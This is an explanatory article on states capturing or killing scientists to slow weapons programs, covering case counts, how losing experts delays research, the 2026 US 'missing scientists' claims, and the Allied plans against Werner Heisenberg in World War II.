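# Killing or removing scientists to halt weapons and technology programs

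## What counts as removing scientists, and how to tell whether it worked

Targeting scientists means capturing, threatening, injuring or killing experts to keep a rival from acquiring a weapon or technology. The practice is about as old as nuclear weapons. In the last years of World War II, Allied and Soviet forces raced to seize Nazi Germany's physicists and engineers, partly to deny Hitler a bomb and partly to use their expertise in their own programs. Governments treat targeting scientists as one tool of counterproliferation, the effort to stop other states from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, alongside sanctions, diplomacy, cyberattacks and air strikes. The practice was covert for most of its history, but in June 2025 Israel immediately claimed responsibility for strikes on Iran that apparently killed at least 14 nuclear scientists.

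A program can also lose people when police arrest an expert, when a regime dismisses or imprisons its own scientists for political reasons, as Stalin's did, or when a rival offers a better job. All of these can fairly be called removal, but they have different effects on the expert's knowledge. Killing destroys it, while capture and recruitment move it, often into the attacker's own laboratories. A threat that works leaves the expert with his knowledge intact but unwilling to use it for that employer. An arrest or a dismissal lasts only as long as the authorities want it to.

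### Counting the cases

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (June 2025), the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark reported nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025. They count a case if a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist while trying to prevent an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have done so, against nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly account for the most attacks; the other two are the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

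Most of the attacks were cheap and low-tech, carried out by gunmen and car bombers. Some were meant to intimidate rather than kill, and some targeted foreigners helping a country build the bomb. In 1980 Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and his firm, SNIA Techint, to warn other Europeans who were helping Iraq.

This definition excludes purges of a state's own scientists, job offers, and attacks by activists. The total also mixes acts with very different consequences, since a German physicist captured in 1945 and an Iranian killed by a car bomb each count as one instance. An earlier count, which Whitlark presented in *Targeting the Talent*, a November 2022 talk at the University of Notre Dame, was narrower and identified 48 cases in which attackers killed scientists. According to the talk's host, the Notre Dame International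 Security Center, she joked that the number is small if the strategy works and large if it doesn't, and the count does fit either view equally well.

The full study may not be out yet. Jordan still listed the paper under "works in progress" when she updated her curriculum vitae in February 2026, after presenting versions at academic conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Until it appears, other scholars cannot easily check which incidents the two accepted, or how they treated the many that no government has admitted. The public article gives a count of attacks but no estimate of how long each one delayed its program. The two judge that removing experts may delay a program, is unlikely to destroy it without other measures, and could increase a government's desire for the weapon.

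### What a program needs its experts for

To build a nuclear weapon a state has to produce the material, turn it into a device, and find a way to deliver it.

The material is either plutonium, which comes out of reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a fast chain reaction, and a bomb usually requires about 90 percent. Enrichment raises that share, mostly with centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall. Iran had reached 60 percent before the 2025 war, which Jordan and Whitlark describe as a technical step just short of weapons-grade. The remaining step is short because only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If none of those are lost, reaching 60 percent means removing about 988 of the other atoms, and going on to 90 percent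 means removing only about 4 more. Killing scientists does not remove uranium that has already been enriched.

Weaponization means turning the material into a working, deliverable explosive. Specialists have to shape the metal core, surround it with explosives that squeeze it evenly from all sides, fire the detonators within a tiny fraction of a second of each other, and supply neutrons at the right instant. Delivery requires a missile or an aircraft, and a warhead small and tough enough for it to carry. An enrichment plant has a large staff of engineers and technicians, whereas a weapon-design group can be quite small, so it matters a great deal which job the victim had.

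It also matters how much of the victim's knowledge was neither written down nor shared by colleagues. Some of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and written instructions do not fully convey it. A technician who has balanced hundreds of centrifuge rotors can tell that one is about to fail before he can explain how he knows. When he is gone, his employer loses that skill even if it keeps his notes.

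Losing a scientist delays the whole program if it holds up a task on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the project's finishing date. Any other task has some slack, meaning time it can slip before it delays the program. If the bomb design will be ready three years before there is enough uranium to fill it, killing the chief designer might set the design back by two years without delaying the bomb. Redundancy (deputies, good records, a second team on the same problem) shortens the setback itself. Israel's choice of victims in 2025 suggests that it took redundancy into account. Jordan and Whitlark describe two of the dead, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, as potential successors to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the reputed architect of Iran's nuclear program, whose assassination in 2020 many blame on Israel.

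### Halted, delayed or hurried along

After a removal, a program may halt, meaning it does not resume. It may also be delayed and reach the same goal later, or speed up because the attack persuades a hesitant government to press ahead. Proponents argue that targeting scientists, as well as removing expertise, deters the state from continuing and warns outsiders against helping. Jordan and Whitlark point out that it could instead lead the public to see the dead as martyrs and rally to the government, which then redoubles its nuclear effort.

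A single killing can both set a program back and strengthen it. The laboratory might lose eight months of work while the program gains a bigger budget and a more committed leader, and only the net effect matters to the attacker. It is also hard to tell a halt from a delay, because a program that has been stopped for five years looks the same in year five whether or not it will restart in year six.

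The main difficulty is that no one can observe how the same program would have gone without the attack. To show that a killing delayed a program by two years, one needs to know when it would otherwise have finished, and governments keep those schedules secret, sometimes while denying that the program exists. Attackers also rarely rely on killing alone. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, air defenses and energy infrastructure while killing scientists, so even a perfectly measured delay would not show how much the deaths contributed. Earlier campaigns overlapped with sanctions and sabotage.

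Attackers also don't choose their targets at random. They go after the programs they fear most, which are often the ones making the fastest progress. If a program advances quickly after an assassination, the assassination might have backfired, or the program might have already been advancing quickly, which is why someone targeted it. You can't tell which explanation is right from even a complete list of attacks, because it leaves out the programs that nobody attacked. Some of those also stopped, such as Sweden's nuclear weapons program, which ended around 1970 without any assassinations.

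Three methods can partly substitute for the missing comparison. Historians sometimes find documents that give a program's own timetable from before the attack. They can also compare the tasks the victims led with tasks in the same program that lost nobody, or compare an attacked program with a similar one that was left alone. All three are weaker than an experiment, and the last yields very few pairs because the data cover only nine programs.

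Most of the available estimates come from people with a stake in them. The Israel Defense Forces described the June 2025 attacks as "a significant blow to the regime's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction". Attackers have reason to claim success, and targets have reason to claim they lost nothing important, if only to discourage another attack. Scholars also bring earlier views to the subject. Jordan had already written a book and several articles on the killing of terrorist leaders, in which she was largely skeptical that it works. Her doubts about killing scientists fit that view, but her argument with Whitlark that Iran may have thousands more people with relevant training does not depend on it.

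### Was it an attack at all?

All of this assumes that somebody removed the scientist on purpose. Covert attackers try to hide that, and Jordan and Whitlark include accidents among the usual causes of death and injury in their cases, so some real attacks are probably missing from any count. In 2026, people in the United States made the opposite mistake and saw a campaign in unrelated deaths.

In December 2025 a gunman murdered Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at his home. In February 2026 another gunman murdered Carl Grillmair, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, on his porch. The writer Jessica Reed Kraus linked the two killings online on February 20, in one of the first posts mentioned in a later CNN account that the Colorado station KRDO carried. Others added names, and tabloids began to number them.

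On April 20, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer and subcommittee chairman Eric Burlison asked the FBI for a briefing on the list (House Oversight Committee, 2026). They wrote of "unconfirmed public reporting" that at least ten people with ties to nuclear secrets or rocket technology had died or vanished. They cited only the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post* for the cases themselves. The total of 13 in IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers* (2026) includes two names Burlison added later and a 2022 death the FBI was reviewing separately.

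The cases look much less alike when examined individually. Loureiro's killer was a former classmate from Portugal who had also shot students at Brown University. He described decades-old grudges on video, according to Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026). Police arrested a suspect in Grillmair's death, a man with a history of trespassing on Grillmair's property. Several of the 13 did no research. Tuquero (2026), who checked the names for PolitiFact in *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, found that they included a construction foreman and an administrative assistant from Los Alamos National Laboratory and a property custodian from a weapons-component contractor. Tuquero also found no evidence for posts claiming that nearly all of the people had worked together. The best-known person on the list, the retired Air Force general William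 Neil McCasland, had left the service almost 13 years before he walked out of his house with a revolver. Another died of Alzheimer's disease at 78, seven years after a car hit her.

In Faye Flam's Scientific American article *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's "missing scientists" cases*, the statistician David Hand roughly estimates how many such cases to expect by chance. About 200,000 American adults go missing each year and about 70,000 people work in fields associated with nuclear energy, so about 50 of those workers should go missing annually. The comparison is imperfect because most missing people turn up again and several on the list have not. Expected deaths provide a firmer comparison. At a death rate of roughly 0.4 percent a year, which is typical of working-age Americans, well over a thousand of the 70,000 would die in five years. The list also drew on aerospace, astronomy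 and pharmaceuticals, which raises the expected number further.

Flam also describes how the pattern grew. Hand calls one error the "near-enough" effect. Fusion research and the study of distant planets were treated as the same subject once Kraus had described both victims as "versed in planetary catastrophes". Particle physicists call another error the "look-elsewhere" effect, in which a search that finds nothing where it started moves on to wherever there is a cluster. No other fusion scientists were dying, so people pointed to four missing people in New Mexico. Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026) presents the objection as a table with four cells. The list fills only the cell for scientists in sensitive fields who died or disappeared. It leaves out those in the same fields who are fine and everybody in other fields, dead or alive. A list of assassinations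 has the same gap if it leaves out the programs that nobody attacked.

Jared Gould countered in Minding the Campus' *13 Dead or Missing Tied to Sensitive Research* that it is not far-fetched to suspect foreign intelligence services, because states do kill scientists and these services are active in American laboratories. He is right that the tactic exists, and he concedes that each case individually has an explanation without a conspiracy. But knowing that states kill scientists does little to show which deaths are examples, and targeting these people would be a strange way to use the tactic. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the committee, told CNN that the country has thousands of nuclear experts and that a foreign adversary could not do much to its program by targeting ten people (Chen, Stambaugh and Boyette, 2026, *At least 10 people tied to sensitive US research have died*).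 Comer told one interviewer that a coincidence was very unlikely and another that the cases could be a coincidence.

None of this rules out foul play in a particular case. Melissa Casias, the administrative assistant from Los Alamos, vanished in June 2025, and a hiker found her body near a handgun the following May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026), the state medical investigator concluded that she died of a gunshot to the head, but her body was too decomposed to determine whether she fired the shot herself. Her family does not believe she did. In August 2026 her death was still part of the FBI's inquiry.

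## How losing experts slows research, and by how much

Laboratories lose experts to retirement, illness and politics as well as to assassination, so researchers can study what a program loses when an expert is gone, and how long that delays it, without access to assassination files.

### Could a state forget how to build the bomb?

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons depend on what is in people's heads comes from a debate about disarmament. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Short of a social catastrophe, textbooks will preserve the physics. But much of the skill of designing and building a weapon is tacit, and it disappears if the people who have it die or retire without training successors. If weapons design stopped for long enough (they suggest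 two generations), a government that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it, which they think would be possible but much harder than most people assume.

Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, draw part of their evidence from the history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Physicists understood the idea of the weapon fairly well by early 1943. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to go to Los Alamos because the job would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

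MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, as they describe in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Designers told them that newcomers acquire a kind of judgment by working beside senior designers for years and by taking part in nuclear tests. The laboratories' simulation programs ran to as many as a million lines of code, but the designers were emphatic that the programs did not remove the need for this judgment. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

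Countries that copied the American bomb still needed years of work and far more people than they first expected. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the device in 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them everything they asked for, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, listed 70 people he wanted for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, someone asked him why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and its copy still took five years. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not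 counting industrial workers.

The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, is the clearest case of inexperience slowing weapons research, because secrecy was not a barrier. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the test tower standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

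MacKenzie acknowledges limits to this evidence. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that only testing maintains their judgment, although the minority who favored a ban did not deny that judgment matters. Most of the designers had worked on sophisticated warheads, and a cruder one may require less skill. Nearly every program had to produce bomb material while it was designing the bomb, so the Soviets' four years don't show how long design alone takes. Some of Livermore's trouble came from trying something new, since it had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

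Skills also stop being tacit over time. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. Laboratories once relied on a single technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now they buy a machine. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to make up for missing skills by buying furnaces, presses and measuring instruments from Western companies, but its program still suffered from a shortage of skilled people. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons program, but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

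The uninvention argument gives less support for killing scientists than it may seem to, because it requires a whole profession to stop working for decades. A killing removes a few practitioners while the others carry on and train new ones. Agahi (2026) argues in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that killing experts in Iran does not erase what they have already taught others. Even advocates of disarmament ask for more than the loss of skills. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

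The best argument for targeting scientists is that there are so few top weapons designers. Dennis reports that the American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. A smaller program might have five and could lose two of them in one morning. But thousands of engineers solved most of the practical problems at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union, too many to kill one by one.

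### Fogbank and the Nth Country Experiment

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's Trident missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 it decided to make the material again for a refurbished version of the warhead, according to a Los Alamos account summarized in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so staff had to reconstruct it from historical records. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the warheads. The nuclear agency had "kept few records of the process", and almost everyone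 who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

The agency tried three solutions at once, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. It built a new plant for $50 million, made small quantities at a temporary site, and worked on a less hazardous substitute. Following the old recipe did not produce the right material at first. Los Alamos traced the problem to an impurity in the original ingredients that modern cleaning removed. The impurity turned out to matter, but the workers of the 1980s had never known they depended on it, so keeping all of them employed might not have solved the problem.

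People disagree about how serious the episode was. In a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, the NNSA said that any plant restarting production of a complex material has such difficulties, that retirements complicated the work, and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico is more suspicious in *Curating the Stockpile*. Officials had cited lost skills like this one as a reason to build new types of warhead, and the group thinks the problem went away once somebody gave it priority. Either way, a rich state lost a skill through neglect and recovered it without most of the original people.

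The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and little experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). According to a summary by George Washington University's National Security Archive, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The three physicists learned that their device, if built and tested, would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

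This is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. They accepted that the basic design of a fission bomb is public knowledge but doubted that a design is enough. The historian Alex Wellerstein makes the same point in Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), writing that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without killing yourself. The three physicists had also already spent years in American universities learning how to do physics.

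The two cases suggest that a program can replace some experts much more easily than others. Three beginners produced a respectable paper design in under three years, so a theorist whose main contribution is a paper design is probably not the hardest person to replace. Fogbank was a production problem, and the agency struggled with it despite having money, records and the finished product in its warheads. An attacker who chooses victims by academic reputation may therefore overlook the person whose loss would hurt the program most, possibly a furnace operator who has never published.

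### Turning a lost skill into a delay

Suppose the program can replace the skill it lost, given time. The delay to the whole program is then

delay = max(0, time to replace the lost skill − slack)

The "max" means that the delay never falls below zero, so a loss that is smaller than the slack costs the program nothing.

If a program needs 24 months to produce its bomb material and 15 months to design the device, and both teams start on the same day, the design team has 9 months of slack. If that team loses people whose skills take 6 months to replace, the design is ready after 21 months, still before the material, and the bomb is not delayed. If the skills take 18 months to replace, the design is ready after 33 months and the bomb is 9 months late, because the slack absorbs only half of the design team's delay.

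The table adds a sabotage of the enrichment plant that sets the material back by 12 months.

| What happens | Material ready (months) | Design ready (months) | Bomb ready (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24 | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| Killings that cost design 6 months | 24 | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Killings that cost design 18 months | 24 | 33 | 33 | 9 |
| Sabotage that costs material 12 months | 36 | 15 | 36 | 12 |
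| Sabotage and the 18-month killings together | 36 | 33 | 36 | 12 |

Sabotage alone delays the program by 12 months and the worse killings alone delay it by 9, but both together delay it by only 12, because the sabotage leaves the design team with 21 months of slack and the killings use up only 18 of them. A spy agency that measured each operation separately and added the results would claim a delay of 21 months.

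The same killings delay a program more if it already has its material. Suppose it has a stock of nearly finished uranium that needs only 3 months to reach weapons grade. The design then determines when the bomb is ready, so the killings delay the bomb by the full 18 months, from month 15 to month 33. Killing designers therefore causes more delay late in a program, when enrichment is almost done, and may cause none early on, when enrichment still has years to run.

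The delay is simple to calculate, but an attacker rarely knows the numbers. He would need both teams' schedules and would have to guess how long replacing the expert takes. Training an American designer of advanced warheads takes roughly ten years, but few programs have to start training a successor after the expert dies. A deputy who already shares the work can bring the replacement time close to zero. The death of a chief designer with two good deputies might delay a program by a few weeks, while the deaths of all three might delay it by years, so the third killing could do more damage than the first two combined.

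Managers can also respond by moving engineers from a task with slack to the one that is now late, or by paying for several solutions at once, as the NNSA did with Fogbank. They can prepare for losses too, which is partly why Los Alamos now trains weapons staff and keeps records. Its scientists still use production records from Rocky Flats, a warhead parts factory that closed decades ago (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The formula also leaves out any extra money that the attack persuades a government to spend.

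### When scientists disappeared from open research

To measure how much scientists contribute, economists use natural experiments, events that remove scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. Simply comparing good laboratories with bad ones does not work, because good laboratories attract money, equipment and students as well as good people, and it is hard to tell which of these is responsible for the results.

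In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including university posts. More than a thousand academics lost their jobs in the first two years. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, depending on whom they had happened to employ. A decade later Allied bombing destroyed university buildings, also unevenly. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare what people and buildings contribute to research.

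Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. If departments' output followed a bell curve, that drop would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move it only to the 48th. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists did not. Losing star scientists did the most harm. Waldinger told the research data company Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments", with effects still visible fifty years later. This is probably because strong scientists hire other strong scientists, so a department that loses its best people also loses its means of attracting strong replacements.

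Science in the 1930s needed little expensive equipment, so this comparison applies less well to research that depends on large machines. A centrifuge plant or a reactor is harder to rebuild than a lecture hall, and the four-to-one ratio in favor of people could easily be smaller, or reversed, for a modern weapons program.

The dismissals also deprived Germany's wartime atomic research of scientists whose work then helped Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Studies of German departments cannot capture this effect, because it came from work done abroad. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen, moved to Britain and then to Cornell, and led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. James Franck resigned from Göttingen in protest and later worked in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. Otto Frisch, who had lost his job in Hamburg, and Rudolf Peierls,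 who was abroad in 1933 and stayed there, wrote a memorandum in Britain in 1940 that helped persuade the British that an atomic bomb was feasible. Peierls then went to Los Alamos with the British mission, as did Klaus Fuchs, a young German communist who had fled in 1933 and who passed what he learned to the Soviets.

Not every exile worked on weapons. Max Born, whom the Nazis removed from Göttingen, settled in Edinburgh and took no part. But an attacker who drives scientists out instead of killing them has to consider where they will go. American officials worried about this when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and thousands of weapons experts faced unemployment. Agahi recounts that the United States helped pay for civilian research so that these experts would not have to sell their skills to any willing buyer. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, was part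 of that effort.

Deaths give a cleaner measure than dismissals, because dismissed scientists can go to work for a rival. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin tracked the coauthors of 112 eminent academic scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for the quality of the journals or papers, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. UC San Diego reported 8,220 coauthors in an account of what seems to be an early version of the study.

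After a star scientist's death, losses were greater among collaborators whose research was close to the star's. Whether they had worked in the same place or known each other well mattered much less. The decline came several years after the death, and MIT News reported that it did not affect papers already in progress. This suggests that colleagues gradually run short of the ideas a star supplied, rather than that a team falls apart without its leader's hands-on skill.

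Azoulay and other economists later found that an eminent scientist's death can benefit the field as a whole. They compared changes in the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with changes in similar subfields whose leaders lived. The star's collaborators published less in the field, as in his earlier work, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Newcomers seem to have held back while the star was alive, out of deference or because the star's circle controlled the journals and grants.

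The economists Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died early. Eight years after such a death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 percent less and produced about 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The loss was concentrated in close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other through years of working together. Among academics, by contrast, physical and social closeness mattered little. Inventors mostly work in companies, on products, with the same few colleagues, and a weapons laboratory is probably more like that than like a university department.

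### What carries over to a secret program

These percentages are small compared with what attackers usually claim. If a design team works 15 percent more slowly after a death, a 15-month task takes about 17.6 months. Working 8 percent more slowly adds little more than one month. In the example above, the design had 9 months of slack, so neither slowdown would delay the bomb.

Studies of scientists' deaths somewhat understate the damage an attacker does, because they measure the survivors' output and leave out the victim's own work, which stops completely. If he was the only person who could do a necessary task, that task stops too. Economists can average across thousands of papers because no single paper is essential, but a bomb needs every one of its parts to work. A program whose average output has fallen by only 5 percent might be stuck on one of them.

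A secret program also draws its replacements differently. The newcomers who revived a field after its star scientist died had read his papers from outside it and could start whenever they liked. Nobody outside a weapons program can read its reports or decide to join, but a government can order people to join. Khariton, for example, did not have to wait for Soviet engineers to become interested in his problem. It's unclear which of these differences matters more, and it probably varies by country.

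The effect also depends on the share of experts lost, and 10 percent is a large share of a department. If Iran had 1,000 specialists in relevant work, a figure used only for illustration, the 14 or more whom Israel apparently killed in June 2025 would be 1.4 percent of them. Scaled down in proportion, Waldinger's short-run result implies a fall in output of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would be too small to notice. This estimate is too low if the 14 were stars, and they were certainly not a random sample. The German losses were closer in scale to the purges in which Stalin and Mao removed their own weapons scientists than to any foreign assassination campaign.

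The decline among academic collaborators took years to appear, which further weakens the attacker's case, because a government racing to finish a bomb might have it by then. The loss would affect a program more if it were meant to keep improving its weapons for decades.

The studies of deaths looked only at scientists who died of causes like illness and accident, whose colleagues had no reason to think they would be next. The published percentages therefore don't include the effects of an assassination on the survivors, who may move house, stop traveling to conferences, accept bodyguards and searches, or find a reason to work on something else. Some may also work harder out of anger. Any of these reactions could change the speed of a program by more than the death itself.

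## How the Allies captured German atomic researchers

The idea of removing Werner Heisenberg, a leading German nuclear scientist, came from physicists who knew him. In the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born theorist working in the United States, discussed the danger of a German bomb with his friend Hans Bethe. He then wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project's theoretical work, that the best course would be "to organize a kidnapping of Heisenberg in Switzerland". William Tobey (2020), a former American nonproliferation official, recounts this from Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. Officials ignored the letter at first, but within about two years the proposal had become an order under which an American agent might shoot Heisenberg.

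### Why physicists feared one man

Werner Heisenberg, who had won the Nobel Prize for his part in creating quantum mechanics, was the most famous physicist still working in Germany. Many of the Manhattan Project's leaders had studied in Germany or worked with him, including some whom the dismissals of 1933 had driven abroad. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how these friendships added to the fear of a German bomb. In the summer of 1939 Heisenberg toured the United States, and at nearly every stop his old colleagues begged him to stay. Weisskopf and Bethe told him he could choose his university. Eugene Wigner wanted him at Princeton, and Columbia renewed an offer it had made two years earlier. He refused them all, and most of his hosts concluded that he was a nationalist who would do whatever his country needed in the coming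 war.

Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who hosted Heisenberg in Michigan that summer, later wrote that "no one but Professor Heisenberg could be the brains of a German uranium project". As late as 1944, Oppenheimer considered Heisenberg's position in German physics essentially unique.

The Americans had other reasons to worry. Germany held the uranium mine at Joachimsthal and had probably captured a large stock of Congolese ore in Belgium. In Norway it had seized Europe's only working heavy water plant. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and can slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor running. But Houghton points out that the Americans already knew most of this by the summer of 1942, when their fear became acute. The new factor was their own research, which had just convinced them that a bomb was feasible. In June Arthur Compton, who led much of the early work, warned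 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Some scientists in Chicago were so sure of a radioactive attack on Christmas Day 1942 that they sent their families to the country.

The Americans were judging the German project largely by its most famous physicist and by their own progress. Tobey suggests that close acquaintance with Heisenberg may have led them to overestimate his role. They knew a great deal about his talent but almost nothing about who controlled the money, the uranium or the laboratories. Walker, the leading historian of the project, writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that the most important administrator among the scientists the Allies later interned was Kurt Diebner, an official in Army Ordnance. Heisenberg contributed theory and was known to be weak at experiments. Diebner did not have the international reputation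 that would have made anyone in Chicago worry about him.

### What the German army had already decided

Historians mostly agree that the Germans were giving up on building a bomb during the war while the Americans were growing more frightened. Reed (2025), in a review of Mark Walker's book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, calls the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 pivotal for both sides. The Americans expanded their program because a bomb might decide a long war, while the Germans lowered the priority of theirs because they concluded that nobody could build one before the war ended.

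The army gave up control of the project early in 1942, and its main physics institute returned to civilian management. Diebner kept a smaller army group of his own. In June Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether a bomb was possible. Heisenberg answered that the science was settled but production would take years. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Speer offered a couple of million marks, the scientists asked for a few hundred thousand, and he then ranked the work below the army's rocket program. By comparison, the Manhattan Project eventually cost about two billion dollars. From then on the Germans tried to build an experimental reactor, with several competing groups sharing too little uranium and heavy water.

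Whether Heisenberg deliberately helped to keep Germany from building a bomb is still disputed. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, Powers and the physicist Jeremy Bernstein debated the question in letters in *The New York Review of Books* in 1991. Powers argued that Heisenberg steered officials away from the bomb and gave some of them a greatly inflated figure for the uranium it would need, although he knew the true one. Bernstein replied that Heisenberg had never made a serious estimate before Hiroshima and was not especially good at this kind of engineering. Klaus Gottstein, who is sympathetic to Heisenberg, rejects both sabotage and incompetence as explanations. He says the project ended because a bomb seemed likely to take too long and cost too much to help win the war.

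Heisenberg understood a good deal about bomb physics. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) prints a talk from February 1942 in which he explained to senior officials how Germany could obtain the material for a bomb. But Germany lacked the industry to produce it in time, so by mid-1942 it had no bomb project that his death could have delayed.

A kidnapping of Heisenberg in 1942 or 1943, intended to slow the German project, might have helped it instead. Heisenberg was holding the project back, by choice if Powers is right and by mistake if Bernstein is right. Diebner's group had arranged its uranium in cubes, which worked better than the flat plates that Heisenberg preferred for years. Without Heisenberg, the Germans could have adopted Diebner's design sooner, though that would still not have produced a bomb.

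### From a kidnapping to a pistol in Zurich

Heisenberg visited Switzerland in 1942, as Weisskopf had expected, and nobody tried to seize him. The Americans revived the plan a year later because of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been Heisenberg's mentor. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and told the Americans about a conversation with Heisenberg in Copenhagen two years earlier. In Tobey's account, he also had a sketch by Heisenberg that he thought showed a bomb, though it was probably a reactor. Bohr's son Aage wrote to Powers in 1989 that Heisenberg had drawn no reactor at all, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books. Bohr persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the Germans were working on a bomb. Oppenheimer had assured Groves that the sketch did not show a workable weapon, but Groves decided to act anyway.

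Groves turned to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA. By February 1944 its officers were planning to kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland, fly him over the Mediterranean, parachute into the sea with him and meet a submarine. If German forces were about to catch them, the officers would kill him. The plan was dangerous enough that his survival cannot have been a high priority. The OSS could not find him, and the plan lapsed.

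In November 1944 the OSS learned that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich the following month. It sent Moe Berg, a former Boston Red Sox catcher who spoke several languages and had spent the year questioning European physicists. Berg carried a pistol and a cyanide capsule, and he was to put Heisenberg out of action if he judged it necessary. Tobey says Berg was to act if Heisenberg gave evidence that a German bomb was close to completion, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says any indication of work on a bomb was enough. Heisenberg was certainly doing uranium research, so under the broader order Berg could have shot him for admitting it.

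On December 18 Berg attended Heisenberg's lecture. Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover to Assassinate the Nazis’ Top Nuclear* cites the biographer Nicholas Dawidoff, who thinks Berg's German was rusty and he had no training in physics. Berg probably relied on the faces of the physicists around him, and none of them looked alarmed. The lecture had nothing to do with bombs, but that proved little, since Heisenberg would hardly have discussed a nearly finished bomb in a neutral country.

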